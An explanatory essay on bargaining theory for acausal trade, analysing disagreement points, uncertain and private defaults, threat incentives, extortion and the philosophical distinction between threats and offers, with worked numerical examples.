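The deal stays at the corner when the probability of harm is small because the corner is optimal for a range of exchange rates between the two payoffs, while each point on a smooth frontier is optimal for only one. The last column below keeps the same harmful default but uses the earlier variant in which help at level $s$ raises the other person's payoff by $2s$ and lowers the helper's by $s^2$.

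| Probability of harm ($q$) | Baseline | Split with a corner | Split with a smooth frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | (0, 0) | (2, 2) | (1, 1) |
| 10% | (−0.1, −1) | (2, 2) | (1.37, 0.61) |
| 50% | (−0.5, −5) | (2, 2) | (2.43, −0.74) |
| 80% | (−0.8, −8) | (2.27, 1.2) | (3.00, −1.62) |
| 100% | (−1, −10) | (2.5, 0.5) | (3.32, −2.18) |

With the smooth frontier, a 10% chance of harm reduces Ben's payoff by more than a third, and a chance above about 27% leaves him worse off than if both had done their own work. Treutlein notes that the Nash solution is continuous in the disagreement point, so a small change in the prior never makes the split jump. But the split can still change quickly with the prior when the possible harm is much larger than the gains from trade, as it is here.

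### Partners who may not exist

Armstrong's series of posts *Acausal trade* starts from a simpler model of uncertainty. The model has a number of rooms, and the agents in each exist only with some probability. They act only in their own room, where they can give up some of what they value to provide what agents in other rooms value. They never meet, and they may not know the others' utilities or even how many rooms there are. Armstrong sets aside the problem of dividing the gains by taking the utility scales as given and calling a deal fair if both sides benefit equally.

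In this model, an agent should weight another agent's contributions by the probability that the other agent exists. Suppose Ana thinks Ben exists with probability $r$, and he keeps a forest for his own reasons that is worth 7 to her. The forest adds $7r$ to her disagreement payoff and the same amount to her payoff from any deal, so it doesn't affect her gain. This avoids the problem with measuring her deals against a world without Ben.

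Doubts about existence also make the split more sensitive to threats. Suppose each thinks the other exists with probability $r$. Full help now costs 1 for certain and brings back $3r$ on average, so each expects $3r-1$ from a deal. Ben's expected loss without a deal is $10qr$. Repeating the earlier calculation, the split stays at full help on both sides until

$$q=\frac{(3r-1)^2}{7r}$$

| Chance that the other exists ($r$) | Each person's payoff if both help fully | Probability of harm at which the split starts to move |
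|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 57% |
| 80% | 1.4 | 35% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 7% |

Doubt reduces the expected harm, but it reduces the net gains faster, because the helper still gives up the full 1 unit. It also flattens the corner, since help that was worth three times what the helper gives up is now worth only $3r$ times that amount. Agents with very uncertain partners therefore can't rely on a corner to make small threats irrelevant.

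### Settling before or after the uncertainty resolves

*Bargaining with Uncertain Disagreement Points* (Thomson and Chun, 1990) and several related papers examine how a good bargaining rule should treat people who know what deals are possible but don't yet know what will happen if they fail to agree. These people can settle now, using the average disagreement point, or wait until they know the real one. One condition, disagreement point concavity, requires everyone to do at least as well by settling now as they would expect to do by waiting.

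The smooth variant shows why settling early can be attractive. Suppose the disagreement point is equally likely to be (0, −10.5), which favors Ana, or (−10.5, 0), which favors Ben. If they wait to learn which it is, the Nash solution gives the favored person 3.75 and the other −3, so each expects 0.375. If they settle now, the average disagreement point is (−5.25, −5.25), and each gets 1. Waiting wastes effort because the weaker person then has to help far more than is efficient.

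In the original example, however, Ana would rather wait. With $q$ at 80%, settling now gives (2.27, 1.2). Waiting leads to (2.5, 0.5) if she turns out to be harmful and (2, 2) if not, or (2.4, 0.8) on average. So the Nash solution doesn't always satisfy the condition. A rule that gives everyone equal gains does, provided the frontier allows equal gains. The average of the deals this rule would reach after waiting is itself a possible deal, and it gives everyone an equal gain over the average disagreement point. Settling now under the rule therefore gives everyone at least as much. But the agents need a way to compare units of utility between them, which the Nash solution doesn't require. Chun (2021), in *Axioms concerning uncertain disagreement points in 2-person bargaining problems*, finds other conditions that both rules satisfy, so agents don't have to give up the Nash solution just because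 the disagreement point is uncertain.

Agents could also prepare for the worst instead of averaging. Bossert and Peters (1999), in *Efficient Solutions to Bargaining Problems with Uncertain Disagreement Points*, consider people who judge a rule by the smallest gain it might bring them. Such people want a rule that nobody can replace with one that raises everyone's smallest gain. The rules that pass this test move everyone's gains up or down together as the disagreement point changes. (If people look at their largest possible gain instead, no rule passes.)

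In the mirrored example, the Nash solution fails the pessimistic test. Each person's smallest gain is 3.75, and a rule that equalized gains would raise it to about 4.9. But that rule would give the favored person a payoff of 4.9 and the other −5.6, so each would expect −0.35, less than if both had done their own work. This can happen because the test measures gains over the disagreement point, and an agent can gain a lot and still end up with a terrible payoff.

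### Defaults that only one side knows

Distant agents can't wait for the uncertainty to resolve, since they will never learn more about each other. But each may already know more about itself than the other knows about it. Suppose Ana knows that she would never harm Ben, while he thinks there is an 80% chance that she would. If each person's disagreement payoff reflects that person's own beliefs, the baseline is (0, −8), and the split is (2.67, 0). Ana gains from Ben's fear that she would harm him, and her own baseline isn't lowered by having to carry out the harm. If she would in fact harm him, the baseline is (−1, −8), and she gets only 2.17. She would then rather pass as harmless, and Ben can't tell the difference.

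A result in *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (van Damme and Lang, 2022) suggests that such differences can't last. In the paper's simplest example, two players must decide which of them gets an indivisible dollar, and each gets 25 cents if they don't agree. If both know each other's attitudes to risk, the standard bargaining rules give the more risk-averse player a larger chance of the dollar. If those attitudes are private, but both players are known to prefer a fair coin toss to disagreement, any symmetric rule that never ends in disagreement has to toss the coin.

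When agreement is certain, the deal cannot respond to private disagreement payoffs, because all types of a player want the same things from it and would all claim to be whichever type got better terms. This argument works for a frontier of any shape if the players' disagreement payoffs are statistically independent. For a straight frontier, van Damme and Lang prove that the conclusion also holds when the payoffs are correlated, as long as every combination of types is possible. Harsanyi and Selten's solution does respond to private disagreement payoffs in the dollar example when these are independent, but it does so by sometimes ending in disagreement.

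The same reasoning applies to Ana, although her secret affects Ben's disagreement payoff as well as her own. If the deal always goes through and Ben can't tell the two kinds of Ana apart, both have to get the same terms. The average baseline of (−0.8, −8) is an obvious compromise and gives either kind 2.27. This is probably the best argument for a prior-based baseline, since it explains why agents should use an average even when one of them knows the truth.

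The argument is weaker if the agents can read each other's programs, because then their defaults aren't private. It also assumes that each type will do whatever would get it better terms, and that this won't affect what the other side does. Agents who reason evidentially may not behave like that. If Ana pretends to be another type, she has to consider what her choice is evidence of about similar agents, including those whose help she is counting on.

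### Should agents forget who they are?

An agent's estimate of the no-deal outcome also depends on whether it treats its own values as evidence about other agents' values. Suppose Treutlein's two sets of values are equally common overall, but each agent expects three quarters of the others to share its own. If a representative of each set bargains before anyone knows which agents will hold which values, both representatives see an even split of everyone's effort as an improvement, from 0.5 per agent to 0.71.

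An agent that already knows its own values expects its goal to get 0.75 without a deal, so the even split would be a loss. Agents of both types would therefore refuse it. Under Treutlein's Nash solution, which uses the beliefs agents hold after learning their own types, they help each other much less and each gets about 0.79. However, his model still takes the weights on the types from the prior. He defends these weights partly by arguing that they seem fair from a position of ignorance.

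Armstrong considers the most extreme version of this idea, in which agents ignore even the fact that they exist. They would all honor an agreement among every possible agent, weighted by a universal prior over values. In the introduction to the *Acausal trade* series, he sets such deals aside because they might reduce acausal trade to maximising a single utility function. A later post argues against them.

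Armstrong's argument starts from the counterfactual mugging puzzle. A reliable predictor tosses a coin and asks you for $100 if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the predictor pays you a large sum, but only if it predicted that you would pay on tails. An agent that thinks about this in advance has a reason to become one that pays, but an agent that first hears of the game after the coin has landed tails gains nothing by paying. Armstrong compares agreements made before existence to insurance that always arrives too late. He thinks they are always like the second case, because no agent can prepare before it exists.

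A critic could reply that a rational agent should follow the policy it would have chosen from behind the veil, whether or not doing so benefits it now. Armstrong answers that an agent that rejected the deal would never have anything to gain by changing its mind. He allows that an agent may have a reason to accept if it might be a simulation run before the real agent existed, or if a large network of other agents enforces the deal. If worlds in which the agent never existed are also real, and it cares about them, dealing with their inhabitants is ordinary acausal trade.

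Armstrong's objection applies to agents who don't exist anywhere. Ana can still average over the kinds of agent Ben might be, or over whether he exists, since these are facts about her world. But the possibility that someone with different values could have existed in her place gives her no comparable reason to lower her disagreement payoff.

### Whose prior?

So far, Ana and Ben have mostly agreed about the probabilities. Treutlein also assumes that all agents start from a common prior and know that they do. He calls this unrealistic for cooperation among humans, and warns that dropping it could reduce the gains from trade or "completely break the analysis". Without a common prior, it is unclear how to calculate another agent's gains, because doing so requires knowing what that agent believes.

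If Ben thinks the chance of harm is 10% and Ana thinks it is 80%, Ben helps fully and expects to get 2, but Ana helps with only 73% of her effort, so he gets 1.2. If their estimates are 5% and 50%, both still aim at the corner of the frontier, (2, 2). The agents' priors therefore don't have to be identical, but how far they can differ depends on the shape of the frontier. One way to avoid relying on estimates is to stipulate the probabilities, as *Nash bargaining with a nondeterministic threat* (2008) does by having a fair coin flip determine who chooses the outcome if talks fail.

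The forum post *Who's afraid of acausal trades* questions whether agents can know enough to have a useful prior at all. It argues that an agent knows only what it can deduce about its trading partner from its own model of the universe, including how others in that universe think about acausal trade, and that even a superintelligence would have far too many possible partners to consider. This objection is stronger against detailed models of particular partners than against rough averages, which only require estimates of how common broad types are. But even a rough average requires some view of how other agents think about trade, which makes the prior circular.

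How often agents adopt harmful defaults depends partly on whether other agents take those defaults into account. Suppose that agents in Ana's position adopt one only if it gets them a better deal. If agents in Ben's position ignore harmful defaults, nobody has a reason to adopt one, so $q$ is 0 and the prior-based baseline is the same as the non-interaction baseline. If they take harmful defaults into account, the outcome depends on how many agents in Ana's position make the same decision. If $q$ starts at 0, a group making up less than 4/7 of them gains nothing by becoming harmful together, because the split stays at (2, 2). But if all of them are harmful, any group that stopped would lower $q$ and get less. The expectation that none are harmful and the expectation that all are can therefore each sustain itself, even if nobody tries to seem more dangerous than they are. To choose between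 these expectations, the agents would already need to know whether a baseline should count threats.

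## What does an agent gain by making its default look worse?

So far, Ana has had her harmful action from the start. Suppose instead that she begins without it, so that she and Ben can each only do their own work or help. Every baseline is then (0, 0), and both get 2. Before any deal, Ana can try to improve her position in four ways:

- She can raise her own fallback, for instance by getting better at her own work.
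- She can acquire a real means of harming Ben.
- She can misrepresent what she would do without a deal.
- She can change her own preferences, so that she would sincerely choose a default that is bad for Ben.

Under every baseline, she gains by getting better at her own work. If the work becomes worth 1 to her instead of 0, the disagreement point moves to (1, 0). Helping Ben now means giving up 2 units instead of 1, so she puts eleven twelfths of her effort into helping him, and the payoffs are (2.17, 1.75).

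Acquiring the harmful action gains her nothing under the non-interaction baseline, but it raises her payoff to 2.5 under the threat baseline and to 3 under the security baseline.

The non-interaction baseline stops protecting Ben if Ana also comes to enjoy harming him, even slightly. Suppose harming him is now worth 0.1 to her instead of −1. She would harm him for its own sake, so the non-interaction baseline becomes (0.1, −10). The Nash solution then gives (3, −1). Under that deal she does her own work and never harms Ben, so she gets 3 by her old preferences too.

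| What Ana changes | Her payoff, non-interaction | Her payoff, threat | Her payoff, security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Her own work becomes worth 1 | 2.17 | 2.17 | 2.17 |
| She acquires the harmful action | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
| She acquires it and comes to enjoy it | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Ana can get the same effect as any of these changes by lying, if Ben believes her, but what she has to lie about depends on the baseline. Under the non-interaction baseline she must mislead him about what she wants, and under the security baseline about what she can do. Under the threat baseline she can exaggerate her abilities or understate how much she would lose by using them.

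Ana can't shift a prior-based baseline by herself, because it averages over all the agents who might be in her position. If many of them change together, their preferences matter here too. The split starts to move when 57% of them would do harm that leaves them worse off by 1, but only 39% are needed if they enjoy the harm.

### Harm as an investment

Unlike better work, which is useful with or without a deal, a means of harm that Ana never uses helps her only in bargaining. Diffractor gives an example for the CoCo value, the threat-based split for players who can pay each other. Suppose you gain access to an option that you don't care about either way, and that the other player would pay $1000 to avoid. The difference between the two players' no-deal payoffs shifts by $1000 in your favour, and you get half of that, so you can demand $500 without ever using the option. If using it would cost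 you $200, the difference would shift by $800 and you could still demand $400.

Players who expect this split have a reason to spend money on developing threats. Suppose a threat costs $400 to develop and both players can develop one. Each is $100 better off developing one, whatever the other does. But if both do, the threats cancel out, the split is the same as before, and each player has lost $400.

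*Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict* (Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 2002) examines how this kind of waste depends on the bargaining rule. In its model, two agents claim the same land. Each divides a stock of human capital between making guns and producing goods, and production also needs land. If they fight, the winner takes all the disputed land, and an agent with more guns is more likely to win. Extra land has diminishing returns, so both would rather divide it than gamble on getting all of it. They can't sign a contract to limit their guns, so each arms first, and then they divide the land by a rule both know in advance.

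The paper compares three rules. Split-the-surplus gives both agents equal gains over what they would expect from fighting. Equal sacrifice makes both agents fall short of their best possible deal by the same amount, where an agent's best possible deal is the one the other is barely willing to accept. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution lies between the two.

Identical agents each get half the land under every rule, so their guns gain them nothing. Yet they make the most guns under split-the-surplus, which leaves them poorest, and the fewest under equal sacrifice, which leaves them richest. Under split-the-surplus, an extra gun directly strengthens its owner's claim, while both agents share the loss of output. Under equal sacrifice, an extra gun directly lowers the best payoff its owner could hope for, because it uses up capital. It helps the owner only indirectly, by making the other agent willing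 to accept less.

Solving a simple case of the model gives an idea of the sizes involved. Suppose the agents have no other land, output is the square root of land times productive capital, and an agent's chance of winning equals its share of the guns.

| Rule | Capital spent on guns | Payoff as a share of the payoff without guns |
|---|---|---|
| Split-the-surplus | 45% | 74% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 35% | 81% |
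| Equal sacrifice | 27% | 86% |

Even the least threat-sensitive of these rules leaves a lot of waste. Anbarci and colleagues found in simulations that the ranking held when the agents differed moderately in resources and technology, but when the differences were large, there was sometimes no rule that both agents preferred. They left the Nash solution out of their proofs because it is hard to compare with the other rules, though in simulations it behaved most like the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

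Equal sacrifice works well for Ana and Ben, even though they differ a lot in that only Ana can do harm. With the threat baseline of (−1, −10), the best either could hope for is 3, so the rule gives (2, 2), and Ana has no reason to acquire the harmful action. However, like the rule of equal gains, equal sacrifice requires a way to compare units of utility between people.

### An experiment with a destructive option

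These models assume that threats work. *Bargaining Under the Threat of a Nuclear Option* (Heinicke, Mill and Orzen, 2024) tested this with 742 people recruited online. In each round, two players had 60 seconds to divide 100 tokens by sending each other proposals. If they failed, each received a fallback payoff that both knew in advance. The fallbacks ranged from 30 to 60 tokens, so in some rounds the players would have earned more in total by not agreeing.

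The experiment had three versions. In the Baseline version, the round ended if the negotiation failed. In the Nuke version, B could respond to a failure by pressing a red button that cut A's payoff to 0 and B's own to 9. In the Threat version, B had to activate the button before pressing it, and if B did this during the negotiation, A saw a flashing red frame. The players changed partners every round, and A didn't find out until the end of the experiment whether B had pressed the button, so B couldn't build a reputation by pressing it and had nothing else to gain.

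When A's fallback is 60 tokens and B's is 30, an even split of the gains gives B 35. Without a deal, B would end up 30 tokens behind A, but pressing the button would put B 9 ahead. Splitting the gains evenly from that threat baseline gives B 54.5. If A is sure that B is selfish and won't press the button, B's predicted share is still 35.

The button made much less difference than the threat baseline predicts. With those fallbacks, B earned 6.7 tokens more in the Threat version than in the Baseline version. In the Nuke version, it earned only 1.8 more, which could have been chance. Averaged over all the fallbacks, B didn't gain significantly in either version, while A lost about 2.5 tokens in the Nuke version. Total payoffs fell by about 3% in the Nuke version and 3.7% in the Threat version.

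B got better terms in the deals that the pairs reached. But the button led pairs to make more deals only when a deal was no better than the fallbacks, or was worse, and not when agreement created value. Although 85% of B players never pressed the button, the rest destroyed enough value to matter, and they did so most often when A had a lot to lose and B had little. A's offers rose by about 8 tokens after B activated the button, but B players mostly activated it against partners who had been making low offers, and they came out no further ahead overall.

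The players' explanations suggest why the threat worked. When asked why others would press the button, 44% named anger as the main reason. Those who had pressed it themselves most often named retaliation (29%), curiosity (26%) and anger (22%). So A had some reason to worry that B would really want to press the button when the time came, even though pressing it was a bad move for anyone who cared only about tokens.

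### Claims that nobody can check

A could see that B's button was real, but it is harder to know what someone would have done without a deal. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) discusses this problem for trades between people with different moral views. In one example, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun-rights charity and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun-control charity. Their donations would largely cancel out, so they agree to give both sums to Oxfam, which they both support. But suppose Christopher was going to give his money to Oxfam anyway. By claiming otherwise, he diverts Rebecca's $1,000 from a cause he opposes without giving up anything himself.

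Ord distinguishes factual trust, which is confidence that the other side will do what it agreed to do, from counterfactual trust, which is confidence that it would not have done so anyway. Penalties and receipts can help with factual trust. Contract law seems unable to help with counterfactual trust, because no receipt shows what Christopher would have done without the deal, and he may not know himself. In another example, Paul gives up meat in return for a friend's donations to fight poverty, but he can't be sure that he wouldn't have given it up in a year or two for other reasons. Longer deals make the problem worse. Ord thinks it is smallest when a deal lasts about a year and the parties are friends or have characters that others know well. It hardly arises in ordinary trade, because buyers don't suspect that a greengrocer would have given the vegetables away anyway.

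Paul could also exploit the problem without lying. If he knows that people will pay him to become a vegetarian, he can put off doing so until somebody makes an offer. He would then truthfully say that he eats meat and will keep eating it without a deal, though he eats it only because he hopes for one.

One could design a bargaining rule to sort true claims from false ones, but the theorem by van Damme and Lang limits how well this can work. If the frontier is straight and every combination of fallbacks is possible, a rule that always leads to an efficient deal can't give players better terms for better private fallbacks.

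The proof treats the players' claims as moves in a game. On a straight frontier, whatever one player gains by a claim, the other loses, so the game is constant-sum and has a fixed value for each player. Players can secure that value by making whatever claims are best in the game, whatever their real disagreement payoff, so neither will settle for less. Neither can expect more, because the two values add up to everything there is to divide.

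A rule can still give a player more for claiming a good fallback if it sometimes lets the deal fail. Suppose two players divide 100 tokens, and one of them has a secret fallback of either 10 or 40. The rule gives this player 50 tokens for claiming 10 and 60 for claiming 40. Claiming 40 is informative only if it leads to no deal at least 20% of the time, because otherwise a player whose fallback is really 10 will claim 40 too. Rules that require equal gains do far worse. If money can change hands and the players' fallbacks are independent, such a rule ends in disagreement unless both players have their lowest possible fallbacks.

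The theorem can fail with three or more players if their disagreement payoffs are correlated. It can also fail on a bent frontier, but only if the payoffs are correlated and each player has at least three possible disagreement payoffs. In van Damme and Lang's example of the bent-frontier case, a player who is almost certain to be facing a weak opponent gets about 0.75, while the weak opponent gets about 0.58.

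They conclude that the standard negotiating advice to improve your best alternative to a deal is incomplete. If the other side can't verify the alternative, improving it may not change the terms. This is true when Ana really gets better at her own work, as well as when she lies.

### What remains without contact

In the experiment, B could flash a warning on A's screen, and Christopher could tell Rebecca about his plans. Ana can't do anything like this. She can gain only if her default is harsh and others correctly infer this.

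Lying therefore becomes very difficult. If Ben simulates Ana, she can mislead him only where his simulation is inaccurate. If he relies on the similarity of their reasoning, he doesn't depend on anything she tells him. Self-deception is still possible, because agents may not know their own defaults any better than Paul knows his. An agent that convinces itself it would have done little for others will also help less in a deal. But the other agents never hear its excuse, and if similar agents make the same convenient mistake, it receives less help too.

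Diffractor proposes that a disagreement point should use only defaults that each side would really choose if negotiations failed. A commenter on the post points out that this gives agents an extra incentive to change their preferences before bargaining, so that what they sincerely want to do is closer to the best threat. The commenter doesn't consider this a very strong objection, since the scheme doesn't seem to encourage honest reporting of preferences anyway. That reasoning doesn't apply to distant agents, because they don't report anything. They can still change their preferences without being observed, and this is the main way left for them to manipulate the baseline.

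A sincere threat is better for Ana than one she merely commits to. Under the threat baseline, she gains a full unit from a sincere taste for harm but only half a unit from commitment. A sincere threat also gives Ben less reason to hope that she is bluffing, and he is better off accepting −1 than suffering −10.

Changing her preferences is still a gamble by her old ones. If Ben refuses, she will harm him and lose 1, when a friendly deal would have given her 2. The change is therefore worthwhile only if Ben gives in at least 75% of the time (compared with 86% for the ordinary threat). She also can't withdraw the threat if it fails, because by then she wants to carry it out.

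Another suggestion in the comments is to base the disagreement point on what people observe when bargaining breaks down. This would expose bluffs but not changed preferences, because if Ana had changed her preferences, she would act as expected. Distant agents also have no breakdowns to observe.

### Would it help to ignore manufactured defaults?

One possible answer follows from the definition of the non-interaction baseline, which is what each agent would do if no deal were possible. An agent that believed no deal was possible would have no reason to change its preferences for the sake of one. If Ben calculates the baseline from the preferences Ana would have had in that case, it is (0, 0) again and she gains nothing by changing them.

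Diffractor has a similar intuition. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. If a car has no steering wheel through no fault of its driver, the other driver should swerve. In the same way, Diffractor would pay someone whom nature had locked into doing something terrible, but not someone who had other options.

The commenter replies that agents who choose their policies in advance can choose to drive straight whenever bargaining breaks down. Agents who follow updateless decision theory choose this way, adopting the policy that looks best before they learn what situation they are in. Such an agent would carry out the threat because having that policy was advantageous, without needing a missing steering wheel or new preferences. This shows that a manufactured default can be real, but not that Ben should reward it, since he can choose a policy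 in advance too.

To ignore manufactured defaults, Ben has to tell them apart from natural ones. This may be easier for distant agents than for neighbours. Ben never sees Ana's preferences and has to infer them from how minds come to value things. That inference leaves out anything she adopted for bargaining, unless he deliberately includes it. Some cases would still be hard to classify. If Ana's ancestors became cruel because cruelty helped them bargain with each other, they did manufacture the preference, but not in response to anything Ben would do, so ignoring it would not have prevented it.

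If at least a quarter of the agents in Ben's position accept only the deal they would have made with an unaltered Ana, Ana no longer gains by changing her preferences. But those who hold out for that deal against an Ana who has changed anyway get −10 instead of −1. Suppose that all agents in Ben's position decide alike, and that every Ana would change if they gave in. Giving in would then get them −1. Holding out would get them 2 with each Ana who is deterred and −10 with each one who changes anyway, so it is better as long as fewer than a quarter of the Anas do so.

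Agents who would worsen their defaults regardless of how others respond may not be rare. A comment on *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* objects that the two sides face much the same choice. Ben wants a policy that doesn't depend on Ana's, so that she will adapt to him, and she has the same reason to want a policy that doesn't depend on his. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* describes two sides who could each commit to a high demand regardless of what the other decides. If both do so, they end up in conflict. Ignoring manufactured defaults therefore removes the gain only for agents who choose their defaults by predicting how others will respond.

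### If threats fail

When neither side adapts, somebody carries out a threat. In *Convergence and Compromise*, a Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) consider how much harm this could do in a future where groups with different values bargain over vast resources. In their example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so she can extort resources from him by threatening to mistreat large numbers of animals. Alice could make the same threat from another universe if Bob cares about animals everywhere. Whether or not Bob gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed.

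Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that carrying out threats with even a small fraction of all resources could destroy most of the value of the future, if bad things matter more than good things or take far fewer resources to produce. If a large fraction were used, this could happen without either assumption. Even if no one carried out a threat, people with the best values could lose most of their resources to extortion, since they may be less willing to make threats themselves. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore favour trying hard to prevent such threats, even if that means giving up a lot, but they are not sure the groups could agree on a legal system that reliably prevented them.

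The example of Ana and Ben shows that a threat can appeal to the person making it and still do the other more harm than good. Ana's original threat is worth making as long as Ben refuses less than 14% of the time. But if he refuses more than 5% of the time, his average payoff is below 0, so he would have been better off if neither of them had thought of trading.

*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* explores ways to make conflict less harmful while the parties commit to bargaining as if it were as harmful as before. If Ana replaced her threat with a mild substitute on those terms, Ben would no longer lose 10 from a refusal. The deal would still be (2.5, 0.5), so Ana would have as much reason as before to acquire the threat.

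## When is a conditional policy a threat, and when is it an offer?

To accept Ana's offers and refuse her threats, Ben first has to tell them apart, and they can look much alike. Ana might help Ben if he helps her and do her own work if he doesn't. Or she might do her own work if he helps her and harm him if he doesn't. Both policies give Ben a reason to help, since helping gets him 2 instead of 0 under the first and −1 instead of −10 under the second.

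The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* entry points out that a robber and a drug company could both say "your money or your life". It distinguishes threats from offers by comparing the outcome the recipient likes less with a baseline of what normally happens. The robber is making a threat because his victim would rather hand over her valuables than be hurt, and being hurt is worse than what normally happens to people who keep their valuables. A travel agent is making an offer because a customer who turns it down gets no holiday, which is normal for people who haven't paid for one.

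If Ben's baseline is 0, Ana's policy of conditional help is an offer, because refusing it leaves him where he was, while her policy of conditional harm is a threat, because refusing it leaves him 10 units worse off. But if she would have harmed him anyway, his baseline is −10, and the policy of conditional harm is an offer to spare him in return for something. If she has always helped him for nothing, his baseline is 3, and a new policy of helping only in return for help is a threat to take 3 units away from him.

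Some proposals combine a threat with an offer, and philosophers call these "throffers". Stevens (1988), in *Coercive Offers*, identifies them by asking how a proposal changes the value of each of the recipient's choices, compared with no proposal. An offer makes complying better, a threat makes refusing worse, and a throffer does both. The three deals that Ana and Ben reached from different baselines fall into different categories:

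| Deal | If Ben helps, he gets | If Ben refuses, he gets | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2), or Ana does her own work | 2 instead of −1 | 0 either way | Offer |
| (2.5, 0.5), or Ana harms Ben | 0.5 instead of −1 | −10 instead of 0 | Throffer |
| (3, −1), or Ana harms Ben | −1 either way | −10 instead of 0 | Threat |

The throffer is the hardest case for Ben. It leaves him better off than if he and Ana had never thought of a deal, but worse off than if she had made only the offer.

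### What is expected, or what is right?

Most of the philosophical debate starts from Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion". On his account, one person coerces another by communicating a credible claim that a choice will have bad consequences, and the other avoids that choice partly because of the claim. Distant agents can't communicate such a claim. But as *Credible Threats* (2025) notes, "threat" can also mean a dangerous feature of a situation, such as another player's option to hurt you. Ana can threaten Ben in this sense if he can work out her policy without a message.

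Nozick counts a proposal as a threat if it makes the recipient worse off than in the "normal or natural or expected course of events". All three adjectives can refer either to what we predict will happen or to what ought to happen. For example, we can "expect" trains to be late because we predict it, and "expect" people to keep their promises because they ought to. Both readings usually classify a proposal in the same way. A robber's demand for a passer-by's purse is a threat on either reading, because we neither predict that she will be shot for keeping it nor think it would be right.

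In Nozick's best-known example, a slave owner beats a slave every morning for no reason. One day the owner promises to skip the next beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with what the slave expects to happen, but a threat compared with what morality requires, since nobody should beat the slave at all. Kiener explains in *Coercion* that Nozick settles such conflicts by using whichever course of events the recipient prefers as the baseline. The slave would rather not be beaten, so the proposal is a threat.

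The same rule can select the predicted course of events. In another of Nozick's cases, a dealer who normally sells an addict drugs for $20 will now supply them only if the addict beats someone up. We may suppose that morality requires the dealer to supply nothing. But the addict would rather keep buying the drugs for $20, so this is a threat too.

Not everyone accepts these verdicts. Stevens classes the slave owner's proposal as a coercive offer, because it improves one of the slave's choices and worsens none. The philosopher Michael Gorr thinks that if preferences matter when the two readings conflict, they should always matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that workers would prefer to be paid for doing nothing, yet it would be odd to call an employer's request that they work a threat. Ben would likewise prefer Ana to help him for nothing, and even her friendliest offer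 would be a threat if the baseline were what he prefers.

Nozick's rule also assumes that one party makes a proposal and the other receives it, but a disagreement point needs a payoff for each party. If Ana and Ben each chose the version they prefer of how the other behaves without a deal, the two resulting payoffs might not both occur in any single course of events, which is also a problem with the security baseline.

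Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987), a standard work on the subject, uses the moral reading throughout. A proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the recipient worse off than they ought to be, often because the proposer would violate their rights. It coerces them only if they also have no reasonable choice but to give in. On this view, telling someone to commit murder or have their flowers trampled is a threat but doesn't coerce them, because they can reasonably refuse.

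Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, objects that this gets the explanation backwards. Socialists and defenders of free markets have long argued about whether employers coerce workers whose only alternative is starvation, and both sides treat coercion as a reason to think an arrangement wrong. It could not be a reason if we first had to decide whether the arrangement was wrong to find out whether it was coercive. Coercion can also occur without any prior wrong. Zimmerman borrows the example of a donor who threatens to stop supporting a college unless it admits more women. The donor never had a duty to give, and is asking for something just.

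The objection is even more damaging when the baseline is used to divide the gains from a deal. Ana and Ben need a baseline to find out what each may claim, but a moral baseline requires them to know this already. It isn't obvious that Ben has any right to control what Ana does in her own universe just because he cares about it. Gauthier's proviso gives one answer, but agents elsewhere may hold other moral theories and so use different baselines. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Wertheimer himself accepts several baselines and thinks the choice depends on what is at issue.

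The predicted baseline also has problems. Zimmerman reports Harry Frankfurt's objection that if we compare a proposal with what the proposer usually does, a shopkeeper who raises a price is threatening customers. Zimmerman prefers to ask what the recipient could have had without the proposer's interference. Suppose an employer stops someone stranded on an island from building a boat and offers them work for a pittance. Zimmerman compares the wage with what they could have earned after sailing home, and calls the offer coercive. This test gives Ben a baseline of 0, even if Ana habitually harms him. It comes close to the non-interaction baseline without relying on a theory of rights.

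### Armstrong's tree

Armstrong treats the problem as a sequence of moves in *Extortion and trade negotiations*. The extorter can leave the default alone or make a threat. If there is a threat, the victim can surrender or resist. If the victim resists, the extorter can carry out the threat or not. With Ana as the extorter, the four possible endings are:

| Ending | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Ana leaves the default alone | 0 | 0 |
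| Ana threatens and Ben surrenders | 3 | −1 |
| Ben resists and Ana carries out the threat | −1 | −10 |
| Ben resists and Ana backs down | 0 | 0 |

Armstrong requires surrender to be the extorter's best outcome, since otherwise the threat has no point. Surrender must also be worse for the victim than the default, and carrying out the threat must leave the extorter worse off than either backing down or the default. Ana's threat meets all these conditions. It is extortion because carrying it out would leave Ben worse off than the default. Every offer in an ordinary negotiation also carries an implied threat to walk away, but walking away only returns the parties to the default.

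The tree doesn't count the throffer as extortion, because Ben gets 0.5 if he surrenders, which is better than the default of 0. Treating the friendly deal, (2, 2), as the default would change this, but it would also make ordinary hard bargaining count as extortion. Suppose Ana has no means of harm and refuses to deal unless Ben accepts 0.5. If she walks away, he gets 0, which is less than his new default of 2.

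Armstrong gives several examples in which people disagree about the default. In the Cuban missile crisis, Americans thought the default was a Cuba without nuclear missiles, while the Soviets thought it allowed countries to station missiles with their allies, as the Americans had done in Turkey. Once Soviet ships were sailing towards the American blockade, the default seemed to be nuclear war, which is worse than almost anything else. In a dispute over a pay cut, a union can appeal to the company's long record of decent pay, and management can reply that the normal state of a company is to make a profit.

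Some negotiators try to move the default without appearing to make a threat. A diplomat might say that the president is crazy and needs a concession, or that the army may get out of control. The diplomat then seems to be asking for help preventing a disaster that someone else would cause.

Extortion in this sense needn't be unfair. Armstrong notes that many boycotts during the civil rights movement would count as extortion under some views of the default, although the protesters only wanted fair treatment. He also thinks having a default matters more than having exactly the right one, because people can adjust to a default once they know it. Distant agents can't announce a default, so they can benefit from having one only if they all arrive at the same one independently.

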